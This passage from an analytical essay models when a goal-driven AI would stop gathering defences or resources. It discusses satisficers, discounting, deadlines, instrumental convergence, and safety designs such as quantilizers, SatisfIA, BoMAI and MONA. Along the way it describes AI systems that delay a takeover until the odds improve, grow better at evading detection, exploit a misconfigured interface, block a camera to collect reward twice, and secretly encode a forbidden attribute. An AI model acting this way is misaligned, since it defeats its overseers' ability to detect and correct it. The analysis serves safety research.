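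The case for taking every reachable galaxy is strongest if defence would succeed with vast resources but fail without them. Extra galaxies would make little difference if attack is so much easier that even a guardian with half the universe would lose, or if defence is so much easier that a few fortified systems would hold against any attacker. Apart from fuel for upkeep and unknown physical dangers, almost all of the case for expanding beyond the nearest stars rests on the possibility that aliens exist within reach and that the contest with them falls between these extremes.

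## When an agent would stop adding defences

The amount of defence required for a given level of safety depends on the resources needed for each halving of the risk. How much defence an agent would take also depends on what else it could do with those resources and on how it chooses between plans. A guardian that needs 18 guards to make its car reasonably safe might still recruit everybody in the country.

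### What the next unit adds

In the halving case, the hazard is 1% × 2^(−R) a year. If the car has to stay red for a million years, an agent with 40 units of defence resources has about a 9 in a billion chance of failing during that time. Each further unit roughly halves the remaining chance, so the gains shrink but never reach zero. A maximiser that cares only about the car and gives up nothing to get resources would therefore take every unit that lowers the hazard at all.

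Suppose the agent also has a second aim that could use the same units, and each unit used for it is worth one billionth as much as the main goal. The 43rd unit of defence lowers the chance of loss by about 1.1 in a billion, so the agent adds it. The 44th would lower it by only about 0.6 in a billion, so the agent stops at 43. In the reciprocal case, where the hazard is 1%/(1 + R), an agent with the same second aim would add many more units before stopping.

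| Value of a unit to the second aim | Units taken, halving | Chance of loss left | Units taken, reciprocal | Chance of loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 33 | 1 in a million | 95,000 | 10% |
| One billionth | 43 | 1 in a billion | 3.2 million | 0.3% |
| One trillionth | 53 | 1 in a trillion | 100 million | 0.01% |
| Nothing | no limit | – | no limit | – |

Making the second aim a thousand times weaker adds only ten units in the halving case, but multiplies the total by about 30 in the reciprocal case.

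An agent that judged each unit of defence separately would never start. Each of the first eight units in the halving case is worth less than a billionth of the main goal, because a car with so few defences has practically no chance of lasting a million years. The agent has to compare whole plans, and sometimes the best plan is to add no defences. If the second aim valued each unit at more than about 5.5% of the main goal, no amount of defence would be worthwhile. If the hazard could not fall below 0.01% a year, even unlimited defences would leave the car a chance of only about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so an agent with any of the second aims in the table would take no units.

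A very weak reason to stop can therefore be enough, at least in the halving case. But the agent does need some reason.

### A threshold for "good enough"

A satisficer that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success could stop at 18 units for the million-year goal in the halving case, or about 195,000 in the reciprocal case. If the car has to stay red forever, the satisficer has to keep adding defences to meet that threshold. In the halving case it can add them slowly, reaching only 25 units in year one million and 50 in year one trillion.

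But a plan to take everything also meets a satisficer's threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so becoming one yields at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer. If the rewrite is simple, it may also be easier than working out a good plan.

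The title is stronger than this argument supports. Commenters on the post objected that an agent already above its threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximiser, which seems right. But such an agent also has no reason to avoid becoming one.

One commenter found a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of only 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, who would hold out for ten and raise the average to nine.

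Guarding something for a long time can create the same problem. Suppose a satisficer plans for a 97.5% chance of keeping the car through each half of a long period, or 95% overall. If the first half goes well, its chance of keeping the car to the end is 97.5%, which is more than it needs, so it can dismiss guards until the chance falls to 95%. The true chance at the start was therefore only 92.6%. A satisficer that foresees this has a reason to bind its later self, which it could do by committing to the original plan instead of becoming a maximiser. Armstrong's commenters made a similar point about agents that choose a whole strategy at the start and keep to it.

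The threshold also has to apply to the right quantity. Under the "count" function, a satisficer that wants the expected number of red years to be at least a million could accept a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion. A threshold on the chance of getting a million red years would rule out that gamble.

Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, distinguishes agents that would approve of a successor that thinks as they do from agents that would accept no other kind. A satisficer would approve of another satisficer, but it might also accept a maximiser. A maximiser with one goal would accept only a maximiser with the same goal, because it expects any other successor to do worse by that goal. Once a maximiser takes over, no later generation would choose to change back. If each generation of satisficing guardians has a 1% chance of handing over to a maximiser, the chance that a maximiser is in charge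 after 100 generations is about 63%. This matters more for a guardian of a permanent state, which will need many successors, than for an agent with a short job, which may never need one.

A satisficer guarding a lasting state could also build a maximiser as a tool, without being replaced by it, and the tool might go on gathering resources after the satisficer had reached its threshold. *Mild optimization*, an article about AI that would paint one car pink and then stop, adds that the same problem arises in smaller steps of an AI's reasoning. At many points, the AI could as easily take the highest-ranked option as a random good one, and a threshold doesn't determine which it takes.

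Yudkowsky and Soares give a broader reason for doubt in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement to their book. They think a mind that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes a little but not too hard, and builds nothing else that pushes harder. They expect that training an AI to avoid excessive effort would produce "something like a surface patch", which would not survive once the AI became a superintelligence. The page offers no experiment to support this prediction.

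They also expect companies to prefer AIs that try hard. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates this with a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The task was to break into some software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the software with a command to print the text, and read the answer from the logs. This is a good example of persistence before success, but it isn't evidence that a model would keep going after it had succeeded, which is the behaviour that matters for a guardian with 18 units.

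*Mild optimization* discusses one design that might stay restrained, the quantilizer, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Roughly, it considers the range of outcomes that would be likely if it did nothing special, and aims for a random one in the top 1%. It would not treat becoming a maximiser as just as acceptable as staying a quantilizer. But choosing from the top 1% can make any particular outcome at most 100 times as likely as before. An undefended car with a 1% yearly hazard has about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A quantilizer that started from that baseline could raise the chance to at most about 0.4%, so it would be safer largely because it would be bad at protecting the car.

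### Other aims for the same resources

A restraint that is part of the agent's own goals should last longer, since the agent would protect it along with its other values. However, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a single preference that isn't fully satisfied is enough to make an AI want all the universe's remaining resources. Whether that follows depends on what the AI's other preferences are about.

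Suppose first that the guardian's second aim, building statues, also uses resources. With 1,000 units within reach, it puts 43 into defence and 957 into statues. It wants no more defence, but its neighbours have still lost everything. A competing aim of this kind determines how the agent divides what it takes, and the claim still holds.

An agent with an insatiable preference can still reach a point where it stops adding defences if it has a second aim that is better served the less the agent takes. For example, it might value people keeping what they own, or matter staying where it is. Let total utility be P(R) − 10⁻⁹ × R, where P(R) is the chance that the car stays red with R units of defence. The first term always rises with R and the second always falls, so each preference is insatiable on its own, but their sum is highest at 43 units.

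A goal can also forbid some ways of acquiring resources, however large the gain. An agent that never takes what belongs to somebody else will leave its neighbours' property alone even if its car is in danger. It may still collect every star that nobody owns, which could be harmless. More worryingly, a rule about what the agent itself takes may leave it free to build a successor that lacks the rule.

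If each halving of the risk takes the same amount of resources, whether the agent has any objection to using more matters much more than how strong that objection is. Even an agent that values leaving a unit alone at only 10⁻³⁰ of its main goal would stop at 112 units. In the reciprocal case it would go on to about 10¹⁷ units, or roughly a million galaxies if each unit is a star.

Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight gives a way to estimate what an AI would lose by leaving humanity alone. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would have to give up that share to keep the Earth lit, which Yudkowsky compares to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. If the guardian's 40 units use the Sun's entire output, giving up Earth's share would raise the chance of losing the car by about one in nine quadrillion. An agent that valued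 life on Earth at a billionth of its main goal would readily spare it.

Yudkowsky would not dispute that. He argues that the rich man could easily pay, but that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. An agent that attaches no value to the Earth would take the sunlight for one chance in nine quadrillion, however large the solar system is.

Small amounts of concern don't always outweigh other goals, though. Yudkowsky and Soares point to chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many humans care about them, because humans also want land and wood. Another farm is still worth a good deal to the person who gets it, so this example is closer to the reciprocal case, or to a guardian early in building its defences, than to a guardian deciding whether to take its 44th unit.

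Yudkowsky expects training to produce tangled goals with perhaps a hundred pieces, at least one of which could always gain a little from one more erg of energy. Another piece might count against using that erg, but not necessarily in the cases where it should. For example, a preference for leaving rock undisturbed would protect asteroids but not people, because people disturb a lot of rock. Satisfying the other pieces could even make matters worse. Redwood Research notes that people who oppose a government have more time and energy to organise a rebellion when they aren't struggling to find food.

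In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument about adding up preferences a simplification of their deeper view about which kinds of mind are simple and stable. So the counterexample with 43 units doesn't refute their position, but it does mean that the conclusion depends on a forecast of what training will produce rather than on arithmetic about preferences.

### Valuing later years less

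An agent might also care less about later years than about earlier ones. Suppose it values the total time the car is red, with each year counting about 1% less than the one before. If ρ is the discount rate and h is a constant hazard rate, the expected discounted time is 1/(ρ + h). This is 100 years with no hazard and about 99 years with a hazard of 0.01% per year, so at that point further defences could add only about 1% of the maximum.

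Reaching that point takes 6.6 units in the halving case and 99 in the reciprocal case. Even an undefended car, with its 1% hazard, gives half of the maximum. An agent whose second aim values each unit at a billionth of that maximum would stop at 29 units in the halving case, compared with 43 for the million-year goal. In the reciprocal case, it would stop at about 31,600 units, compared with 3.2 million.

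Discounting most affects defences that take a long time to build or that guard against distant dangers. At 1% a year, everything more than 10,000 years from now accounts for about 4 parts in 10⁴⁴ of the total discounted value. Even at one part in a million a year, everything after the earliest expected meeting with aliens, 200 million years from now, accounts for about one part in 10⁸⁷. A guardian would therefore not prepare for aliens if it had to give up anything at all to do so.

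However, discounting doesn't stop a maximiser that gives up nothing by using more resources, because the last 1% is still a gain, and so is one part in 10⁸⁷. Discounting also changes the goal. The "always" function gives a single score to an entire history rather than scoring each year, so an agent that counts later years for less no longer has that function.

Discounting has one advantage over a threshold as a restraint. An agent that discounts at a constant rate has no reason to build a successor that doesn't, because by its own standards such a successor would sacrifice too much for the distant future. Developers would still have to get the discount rate into the AI. Alexander Turner and colleagues made a well-known conjecture that the best policies for many goals tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*,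 they offered it only for discount factors close to one, that is, for agents that give each step almost as much weight as the step before. How far ahead such an agent looks depends on the length of a step. A factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about a century if each step is a year, but less than two minutes if each step is a second.

### Defences that provoke resistance

Even a single-minded maximiser has no use for more resources if collecting them creates more danger than it removes. Suppose that each unit the guardian holds alarms its neighbours enough to add one in a million to the yearly hazard. In the halving case, the 13th unit removes slightly more risk than it adds, but the 14th doesn't. The guardian therefore stops at 13, with a total hazard of about 1.4 in 100,000 a year, even if further units are free.

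A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might make only modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail. Armstrong made an exception to his argument for cases where other agents penalise maximisers. If humans could reliably recognise a maximiser and would shut it down, becoming one would be a bad plan for a satisficer.

Whether such restraint lasts depends largely on the goal's time span, as does the choice between standing defences and disarming opponents. With 13 units, the car has a 99.86% chance of lasting a century but less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a million years. Suppose seizing control would end all danger to the car, but a failed attempt would lose it. Only a guardian with the million-year goal should then accept very poor odds of success.

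The agent would do better still to wait for good odds. Suppose its chance of seizing control is 50% today and will be 99% in 50 years, because its abilities are growing faster than its neighbours'. Waiting adds only about 0.07% to the chance of losing the car. Resistance would then delay the attempt by half a century but not prevent it. A guardian that discounted the future at 1% a year would hold back both now and later unless success were nearly certain, because the peaceful arrangement already gives it 99.86% of the maximum.

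Punishing an AI's early misbehaviour may only teach it to wait. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which developers catch an AI misbehaving and train it not to. Each round of training makes the AI better at avoiding detection, until the developers see no misbehaviour at all, and eventually the AI is confident enough to take over. In this scenario, an AI that is delaying looks much the same from outside as one that is showing restraint.

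The danger of provoking others permanently restrains an agent with a lasting-state goal only if their ability to resist keeps pace with the agent's own power and the agent can't gather resources in secret. Otherwise, the agent needs only one good opportunity at any time in the future. The same resistance may be enough to restrain an agent whose goal ends before that opportunity is likely to come.

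### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad's paper challenges the step from "power would help this agent" to "this agent would disempower humanity". It separates three claims that people often conflate under the name "instrumental convergence". The first is that some things, such as resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

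Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people want a salary, but few would rob a bank, and fewer still want to rule the world. Establishing the third claim requires showing that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

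A common defence of the third claim is that AI systems will probably end up with goals their makers did not intend. Thorstad replies that small errors are not enough. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have a misaligned goal but would not endanger anyone. To be dangerous, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed that harm. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, and mentions an agent that was rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry and learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks that such examples come mostly from simple systems, and that no known case comes close to an error as large as the argument needs. He also thinks that the mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not supply the missing evidence.

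He also describes asking GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible if it were superintelligent. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with a real opportunity, since an agent can understand an objection and still disregard it.

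The third claim is easier to defend for lasting-state goals than for goals in general. The more disempowering humanity would protect an AI's goal, the worse the AI must consider it in order to refuse. Suppose that people, left free, create a 0.1% yearly risk to the car, that only disempowering them would remove it, and that the AI is sure it would succeed. If the car has to last a century, disempowerment raises its chance of survival by about 9.5 percentage points, so the AI would refuse if it considered disempowering humanity even a tenth as bad as losing the car. If the car has to last a million years, disempowerment raises the chance from practically zero to practically one, so the AI would refuse only if it considered disempowering humanity at least about as bad as losing the car. An amount of concern for humans that makes an AI safe when its goal is short-term might therefore be far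 too little when its goal is permanent.

Tarsney (2025) gives a more general reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose final goals are unknown. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may not predict much, because we often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, one option might bring money and the other allies. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Whatever its goals, an agent that could bring about any outcome could choose the one it liked best, so no other position could offer it anything better.

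That reply works best for agents that care only about how things end up. If an agent objects to seizing power, it can't use the power it gains to undo the seizure. Thorstad's bank example is of this kind, since no amount of money would undo the robbery. Tarsney doesn't claim to defend the whole case for expecting catastrophe, and considers it unclear whether it will be hard to reliably remove unwanted tendencies from AI agents.

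The remaining dispute is whether an AI with a lasting-state goal would also object strongly enough to taking control. Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't settle this. But an argument that most agents would object is only limited reassurance if one agent that doesn't object could take everything.

### Aiming at a range instead of a maximum

Some researchers want to build agents that don't maximise at all. In the SatisfIA project, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues design agents that try to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target, whereas a satisficing agent accepts any total above a threshold. At each step, a SatisfIA agent works out the highest and lowest expected totals it could still reach. It then picks one action that would fall short of the target and one that would overshoot it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected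 total equal the target.

Suppose the target is a 95% chance of keeping the car red for a million years. In the halving case, 17 units give 92.7% and 18 give 96.3%, so to meet the target the agent could choose 18 units with a probability of 65% and 17 otherwise. Unlike a satisficer, this agent has a reason not to hand the job to a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the target.

But an agent could hit the 95% target by seizing the galaxy with a probability of 95% and painting the car blue otherwise. SatisfIA's post gives a similar warning about an AI with a target for the Earth's average temperature, which might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. A target therefore leaves many plans open, some of them terrible, and the researchers want to choose among them using separate safety criteria, such as changing little in the world. *Non-maximizing policies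 that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several quantities at once, whose expected totals must fall within a bounded set. The developers could then ask for a chance between 94% and 96% and an expected use of 15 to 20 units of resources, which would limit resource use directly.

An agent with an exact target of 95% safety would have to make the car more dangerous if it turned out to be 99% safe with no effort. Widening the target to anything from 95% to 100% would remove that problem, but an agent that maximised safety would then also meet the target.

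A target of this kind does help with long periods in one respect. The satisficer in the earlier example lowered its standard to 95% at the halfway point, whereas SatisfIA's algorithm adjusts the target as events unfold to keep the overall expectation the same. An agent that had planned for 97.5% in each half would still aim for 97.5% in the second.

However, the published guarantee doesn't cover a state that must last forever. It applies to a single task in a finite model of the world that never returns to an earlier state, and it assumes that the model predicts events correctly. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, but a permanent goal has no end. The target must also be achievable, and a 95% chance of permanence is unachievable if the hazard can't be reduced below some fixed level above zero. If there is no such limit, the guardian must still keep adding defences, as a satisficer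 would.

Developers could instead set a separate target for each century, after which the agent SatisfIA describes would become inactive until somebody gave it a new task. If the car had a 95% chance of surviving each century, it would more likely than not be lost within 14 centuries. But people could decide every hundred years whether they still wanted it guarded.

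## Goals completed once, and goals with an end date

An AI whose goal is only to make its car red once can stop guarding the car when it is painted. Until then, the AI still has something to protect, because it can't finish the job if somebody steals the paint or switches the AI off. But if the chance of such an interruption is 1% a year and the job takes a day, the chance that day is only about one in 36,500.

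If one-time goals created the same open-ended need for resources as lasting-state goals, the problem would apply to maximisers in general, and giving AI systems shorter goals wouldn't help. The main argument that one-time goals do create this need starts from the fact that an agent can never be certain it has succeeded.

### An agent that can't be sure it has finished

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI might keep acting even after completing a limited goal. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn everything it could reach into paperclips, so suppose its makers ask for exactly one million instead. After making and counting them, the AI still can't rule out that its memory is false or that it hallucinated the whole production run. Another count would make such an error slightly less likely, so the AI might always expect more from further action, and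 from building more machinery, than from stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion".

Arbital gives a similar example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron some time before 1pm. The broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. The broomstick pours until the workshop floods, even though the goal concerns one cauldron, ends at 1pm, and needs only a few buckets for the top score. It maximises expected utility, and it is never completely certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera might be broken or its memory corrupted, so another bucket always makes success slightly more likely.

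When in doubt, the paperclip AI checks its work, while the broomstick repeats it. Repeating the work suits goals that extra work can't spoil, such as painting a car, but it would ruin a goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Either response helps only if the agent can still fix a failure.

### Doubt about the past and danger in the future

Suppose an AI has just painted the car and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it failed without noticing, perhaps because it painted the wrong car. It can order an inspection that always passes a red car but also passes one failure in 100. If the car passes, the chance of failure falls to about one in 100,000. Passing a second, independent inspection would cut it to about one in ten million. The first inspection therefore raises the AI's chance of success by about one in 1,000, the second by about one in 100,000, and each later one by a hundredth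 as much as the one before.

If a second aim gives the effort of an inspection one ten-billionth of the weight of the main goal, the AI stops after four inspections. Making the second aim a hundred times weaker adds one inspection. Each inspection has the same effect as between six and seven units of defence in the halving case.

Because the initial doubt was one in 1,000, even a perfect inspection can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. That doubt doesn't grow with time, since whether the car was red yesterday is a settled fact. However, the risk of losing an unguarded car accumulates, and at a hazard of 1% a year it reaches 63% within a century. A perfect record of the car's colour so far does nothing to reduce that risk. Under the "always" function, if an inspection finds the car blue, the goal has already failed.

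Checks can share a fault, just as barriers can. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that everything the AI perceives is false. The inspections can't lower its doubt below that, and after the second one this possibility accounts for most of the remaining doubt. Bostrom's AI would respond by building better instruments and more computers, but if it is hallucinating, it may be hallucinating the new instruments too. If no resources can reduce this doubt, it gives the AI no reason to gather more of them.

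Bostrom's conclusion still holds for a maximiser that has no other use for resources and thinks they might help a little. It would use a star's resources to reduce its doubt slightly below one in 10¹⁵. But this is a much weaker argument than the one about defence, because the gain is tiny from the start and shrinks quickly. Agents with several goals, like those Thorstad describes, would soon stop acquiring resources for this purpose because they would have other uses for them.

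In one respect, though, an agent with a one-time goal may be harder to deter than a guardian. A guardian that provokes its neighbours risks losing the car, whereas an agent that has almost certainly finished has almost nothing left to lose. Suppose that seizing a country's computers would lower the agent's doubt that it had finished by one in a trillion, with a 50% chance that people would shut it down in the attempt. A shutdown would only prevent it from doing more checking, so a single-minded maximiser would try. However, the agent also has very little to gain, so even a very slight dislike of conflict would be enough to stop it.

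### Milk as soon as possible, or within ten minutes

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's desires were picked at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping the same desires. But he has also described an AI that seems to have no reason to hoard anything, because its only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own mind, inventing new technology or collecting resources would only delay the delivery.

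That seems right about the time before the delivery. Afterwards, the AI is in the same position as the one with the paperclips, and it might turn the Earth into computers to confirm that the milk had arrived. One suggested fix is to ask for the milk within ten minutes. When the time is up, the AI has either delivered the milk or failed, and nothing it does later can change that.

How serious the problem is depends on what "as soon as possible" means. Suppose the delivery loses half its value with every ten minutes it takes. If the AI finds out after an hour that it never delivered the milk, a late delivery is still worth 1/64 of an instant one. After a day it is worth about 4 parts in 10⁴⁴, so the AI has almost no reason to check. Now suppose every minute of delay reduces the value by the same amount. If the milk never arrived, a minute saved next year is worth as much as a minute saved today.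 An AI with this goal might fetch the milk in much the same way as the first but behave very differently afterwards, because its reason to keep checking stays just as strong for as long as the doubt lasts.

The ten-minute limit solves the problem, at least for the time after the deadline, because even a maximiser with no other aim gains nothing by checking in the eleventh minute. Discounting, by contrast, leaves some gain, however small, in every later year.

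### What happens before the deadline

A maximiser with a deadline can still use everything it can reach in the time allowed. In the cauldron example, the broomstick's job ended at 1pm, and it flooded the workshop before then. An AI with ten minutes to deliver milk might send five robots to five shops, turn all the traffic lights green, and reserve the last two minutes for inspections.

A deadline limits the resources an agent can reach. *Superintelligence 12* notes that a short horizon should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable relative to working directly on the problem. Nobody can build a chip factory in ten minutes. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so an agent would need at least about eight and a half years to bring back resources from it, and would have no use for that star if its goal ended sooner. If the goal ended in a century, the agent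 could in principle draw on everything within 50 light years, perhaps 2,000 stars, although building and launching the probes would take up some of the time.

The length of the period makes a large difference, even on Earth. The table below uses the same car, with a 1% yearly hazard, and an agent that, because of its second aim, values each unit of defence at a billionth of the main goal.

| Time the car must stay red | Chance of loss with no defences | Units taken, halving | Units taken, reciprocal |
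|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 0.003% | 14 | 165 |
| A year | 1% | 23 | 3,200 |
| A century | 63% | 29 | 31,600 |
| A million years | practically 100% | 43 | 3.2 million |

A million years is 365 million times as long as a day. For the longer period, the agent takes about three times as many units in the halving case and about 19,000 times as many in the reciprocal case. Without the second aim, it would take as many units as it could in every row, even for a day.

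The chance of loss with no defences also limits what the agent could gain by drastic action. A guardian that needs the car to stay red for a day should reject any plan that has more than a one-in-36,500 chance of losing it. It is hard to imagine seizing a country, or even the neighbour's house, that safely. The limit is one in 100 for a year and 63 in 100 for a century. A deadline therefore restrains an agent mainly by leaving it little to gain. That restraint fails if the agent can take control secretly and without risk, since even a 0.003% gain would be worth having.

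A short deadline also fails to make an agent safer if it leaves too little time to do the job in an ordinary way. Unlike guarding a car for a day, which is nearly certain to succeed without any effort, curing a disease by Friday is nearly certain to fail. An agent with that goal has much to gain from drastic measures and no time for slower ones. Similarly, if the grocery store is nine minutes away each way, an AI with ten minutes to deliver the milk has a reason to take some from the neighbour's fridge.

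Arbital defines a task as a goal that is limited in space and effort as well as time. The cauldron goal is limited in space and time, but a maximiser would pursue it without limiting its effort. Arbital suggests making the broomstick a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. This seems to make the goal a task, although the broomstick could still choose a plan that floods the workshop. Every part of the AI would also need to limit its effort. A component that tried to use memory as efficiently as possible might never run out of improvements to make, even after the broomstick had stopped pouring.

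Giving an AI a recurring goal is another way to discourage endless checking. Suppose an AI has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the world's computers to recount this year's batch might lower its doubt by one in a trillion. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that people would fight back and stop next year's production, the AI expects to lose far more than it gains, so it counts a few times and moves on. But the AI now has a factory to defend indefinitely against anyone who might close it, just as the AI that wanted Byrnes's reward button pressed again and again had the button to defend. The risk that people will fight back also restrains the AI only as long as they could win.

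### What can outlast a deadline

A time-limited goal gives an agent no reason to care about what it leaves behind. Arbital points out that the broomstick could go on to destroy the world after 1pm, because nothing in its instructions counts against that. An AI that guarded the car for a year with 23 armed robots would have no reason to switch them off at midnight on the last day. It would even have a slight reason not to fit them with timers, since a timer might go off early. The AI could also hand the job to a successor with an "always" goal, because such a successor might protect the car just as well during the year.

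The owner could add a requirement that the robots be switched off and the garage restored by the end of the year. This covers only what she can list and inspect by then, not damage that appears later, such as poison seeping from the garage into the groundwater. To prevent that, the AI again has to care about what happens after the deadline. Its stake in later years can still be much smaller than a guardian's if it only has to avoid causing harm, rather than prevent harm from every source.

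A series of short goals can also add up to a long one. Suppose the owner asks for one year of protection and renews the request every year. In the halving case, an AI that cares only about the current year still takes 23 units, which leaves about a one-in-840-million chance of losing the car each year. After a million renewals, the car has a 99.9% chance of having stayed red throughout. In the reciprocal case, 3,200 units a year give the car a 99.97% chance of lasting a century but only a 4% chance of lasting a million years. The owner can therefore get very long protection from AIs that care only about the current year if each halving of the risk takes few resources.

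Unlike a guardian with a million-year goal, such guardians would never start a wall that took two years to build, and they would have no reason to disarm a neighbour who might become dangerous in ten years. They also wouldn't care whether the owner renewed the request. But if the AI's score adds up all the years for which it receives an order, it has a "count" goal that it adds to year by year, and a reason to make sure that the owner keeps asking. It could do this by persuading her or by making it impossible for her to refuse.

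Selection could have a similar effect on AIs that don't care about renewal. If owners renew the systems they want to keep and retire the rest, systems that happen to influence their owners will become more common, regardless of the goals their designers intended.

Developers also need to specify whether a one-year goal ends on a fixed date or always covers the next 12 months. If it always covers the next 12 months, the deadline never arrives, so the AI would hold its 23 units forever, although it would still neglect any defence that took more than a year to become useful.

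Short-term wants may still grow into longer ones, though many human wants simply go away. Someone may open an apple pie shop because it makes money and close it when it doesn't, without ever trying to make it last forever. If AI systems' goals come and go like this, they may need little permanent defence. But the owner will fight off threats to the shop while it is open, and usually runs it to satisfy a more lasting want, such as financial security. In an AI, one such lasting want could be enough to use up the leftover resources.

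Training a system on short tasks doesn't guarantee that it will have only short-term goals. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) still write coherent paragraphs. They add that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue things that its reward never directly encouraged.

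### Agents that care only about the current episode

Several researchers have tried to build a time limit into the agent itself. Their designs have different aims, so it helps to test them all on the same example. In this example, a customer wants a disease eradicated, which is a one-time goal, and wants it to stay eradicated, which is a lasting-state goal.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an AI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can print text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the AI receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. A time limit ensures that every episode ends.

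BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. Even a fully worked-out plan to take over the world would therefore earn it no more reward. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, they hope the design will inform safe systems that are practical to run.

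The AI also has to come to believe, from experience, that outside events can't affect its rewards. If it suspects that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, it could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the number. A world model in which this trick works could fit all of the AI's past observations, as long as nobody had ever tampered with the memory.

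Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favour models that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. Such a model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, whereas a model in which outside events affect the current rewards must also track those events. They prove that with a severe enough penalty on memory, the AI will very probably end up planning only with harmless models. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true model. Their evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among successful game-playing and control programs, those for larger environments used more memory.

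The proof is also about the long run, and the paper gives only informal reasons to expect the AI to be safe before it has learned enough. No real computer could run BoMAI, because the computer would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

Even a practical version of BoMAI could act only by giving advice, and that advice would only have to convince the operator. If asked how to keep a disease away for a century, BoMAI would earn the same reward for a plan that fails in year 30 as for one that works, as long as both looked equally good at the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators could become better judges by using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the plan. That should help with mistakes people can recognise once somebody points them out. But only the people outside the room would have the lasting goal, and they would have to carry out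 the plan and notice if it stopped working.

### Borrowed foresight

MONA, the method described by Farquhar and colleagues, relies on people for foresight instead of removing it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present reward plus all the rewards it expects later. MONA trains it to maximise

r(now) + a(now),

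where r is the immediate reward and a is an overseer's judgement of how useful the present action will be for the future. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing how things turn out.

Suppose buying the house next door would keep the car red for longer. An ordinary agent could learn to buy the house from the later rewards, even if nobody understood why it worked. A MONA agent would learn to buy it only if the overseer thought that was a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent has an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still have a reason to mislead the overseer about its current step.

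One experiment used a small grid world to test how far ahead an agent can safely look. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera detects the box and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. With an optimisation horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. A longer horizon also made up for the overseer's poor foresight, so developers could have a reason to lengthen it.

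A user who wants a lasting result can do more with MONA than with BoMAI, because the agent can work in the outside world and the overseer can reward it today for setting up a good disease surveillance system. An overseer who would approve of laboratories but not of an army also limits the agent's means. However, the agent can't learn from whether the disease actually stayed away. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on simulated outcomes in a loan application task. The agent was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but it learned to pass it on secretly through the tone of a summary. MONA had previously prevented this behaviour.

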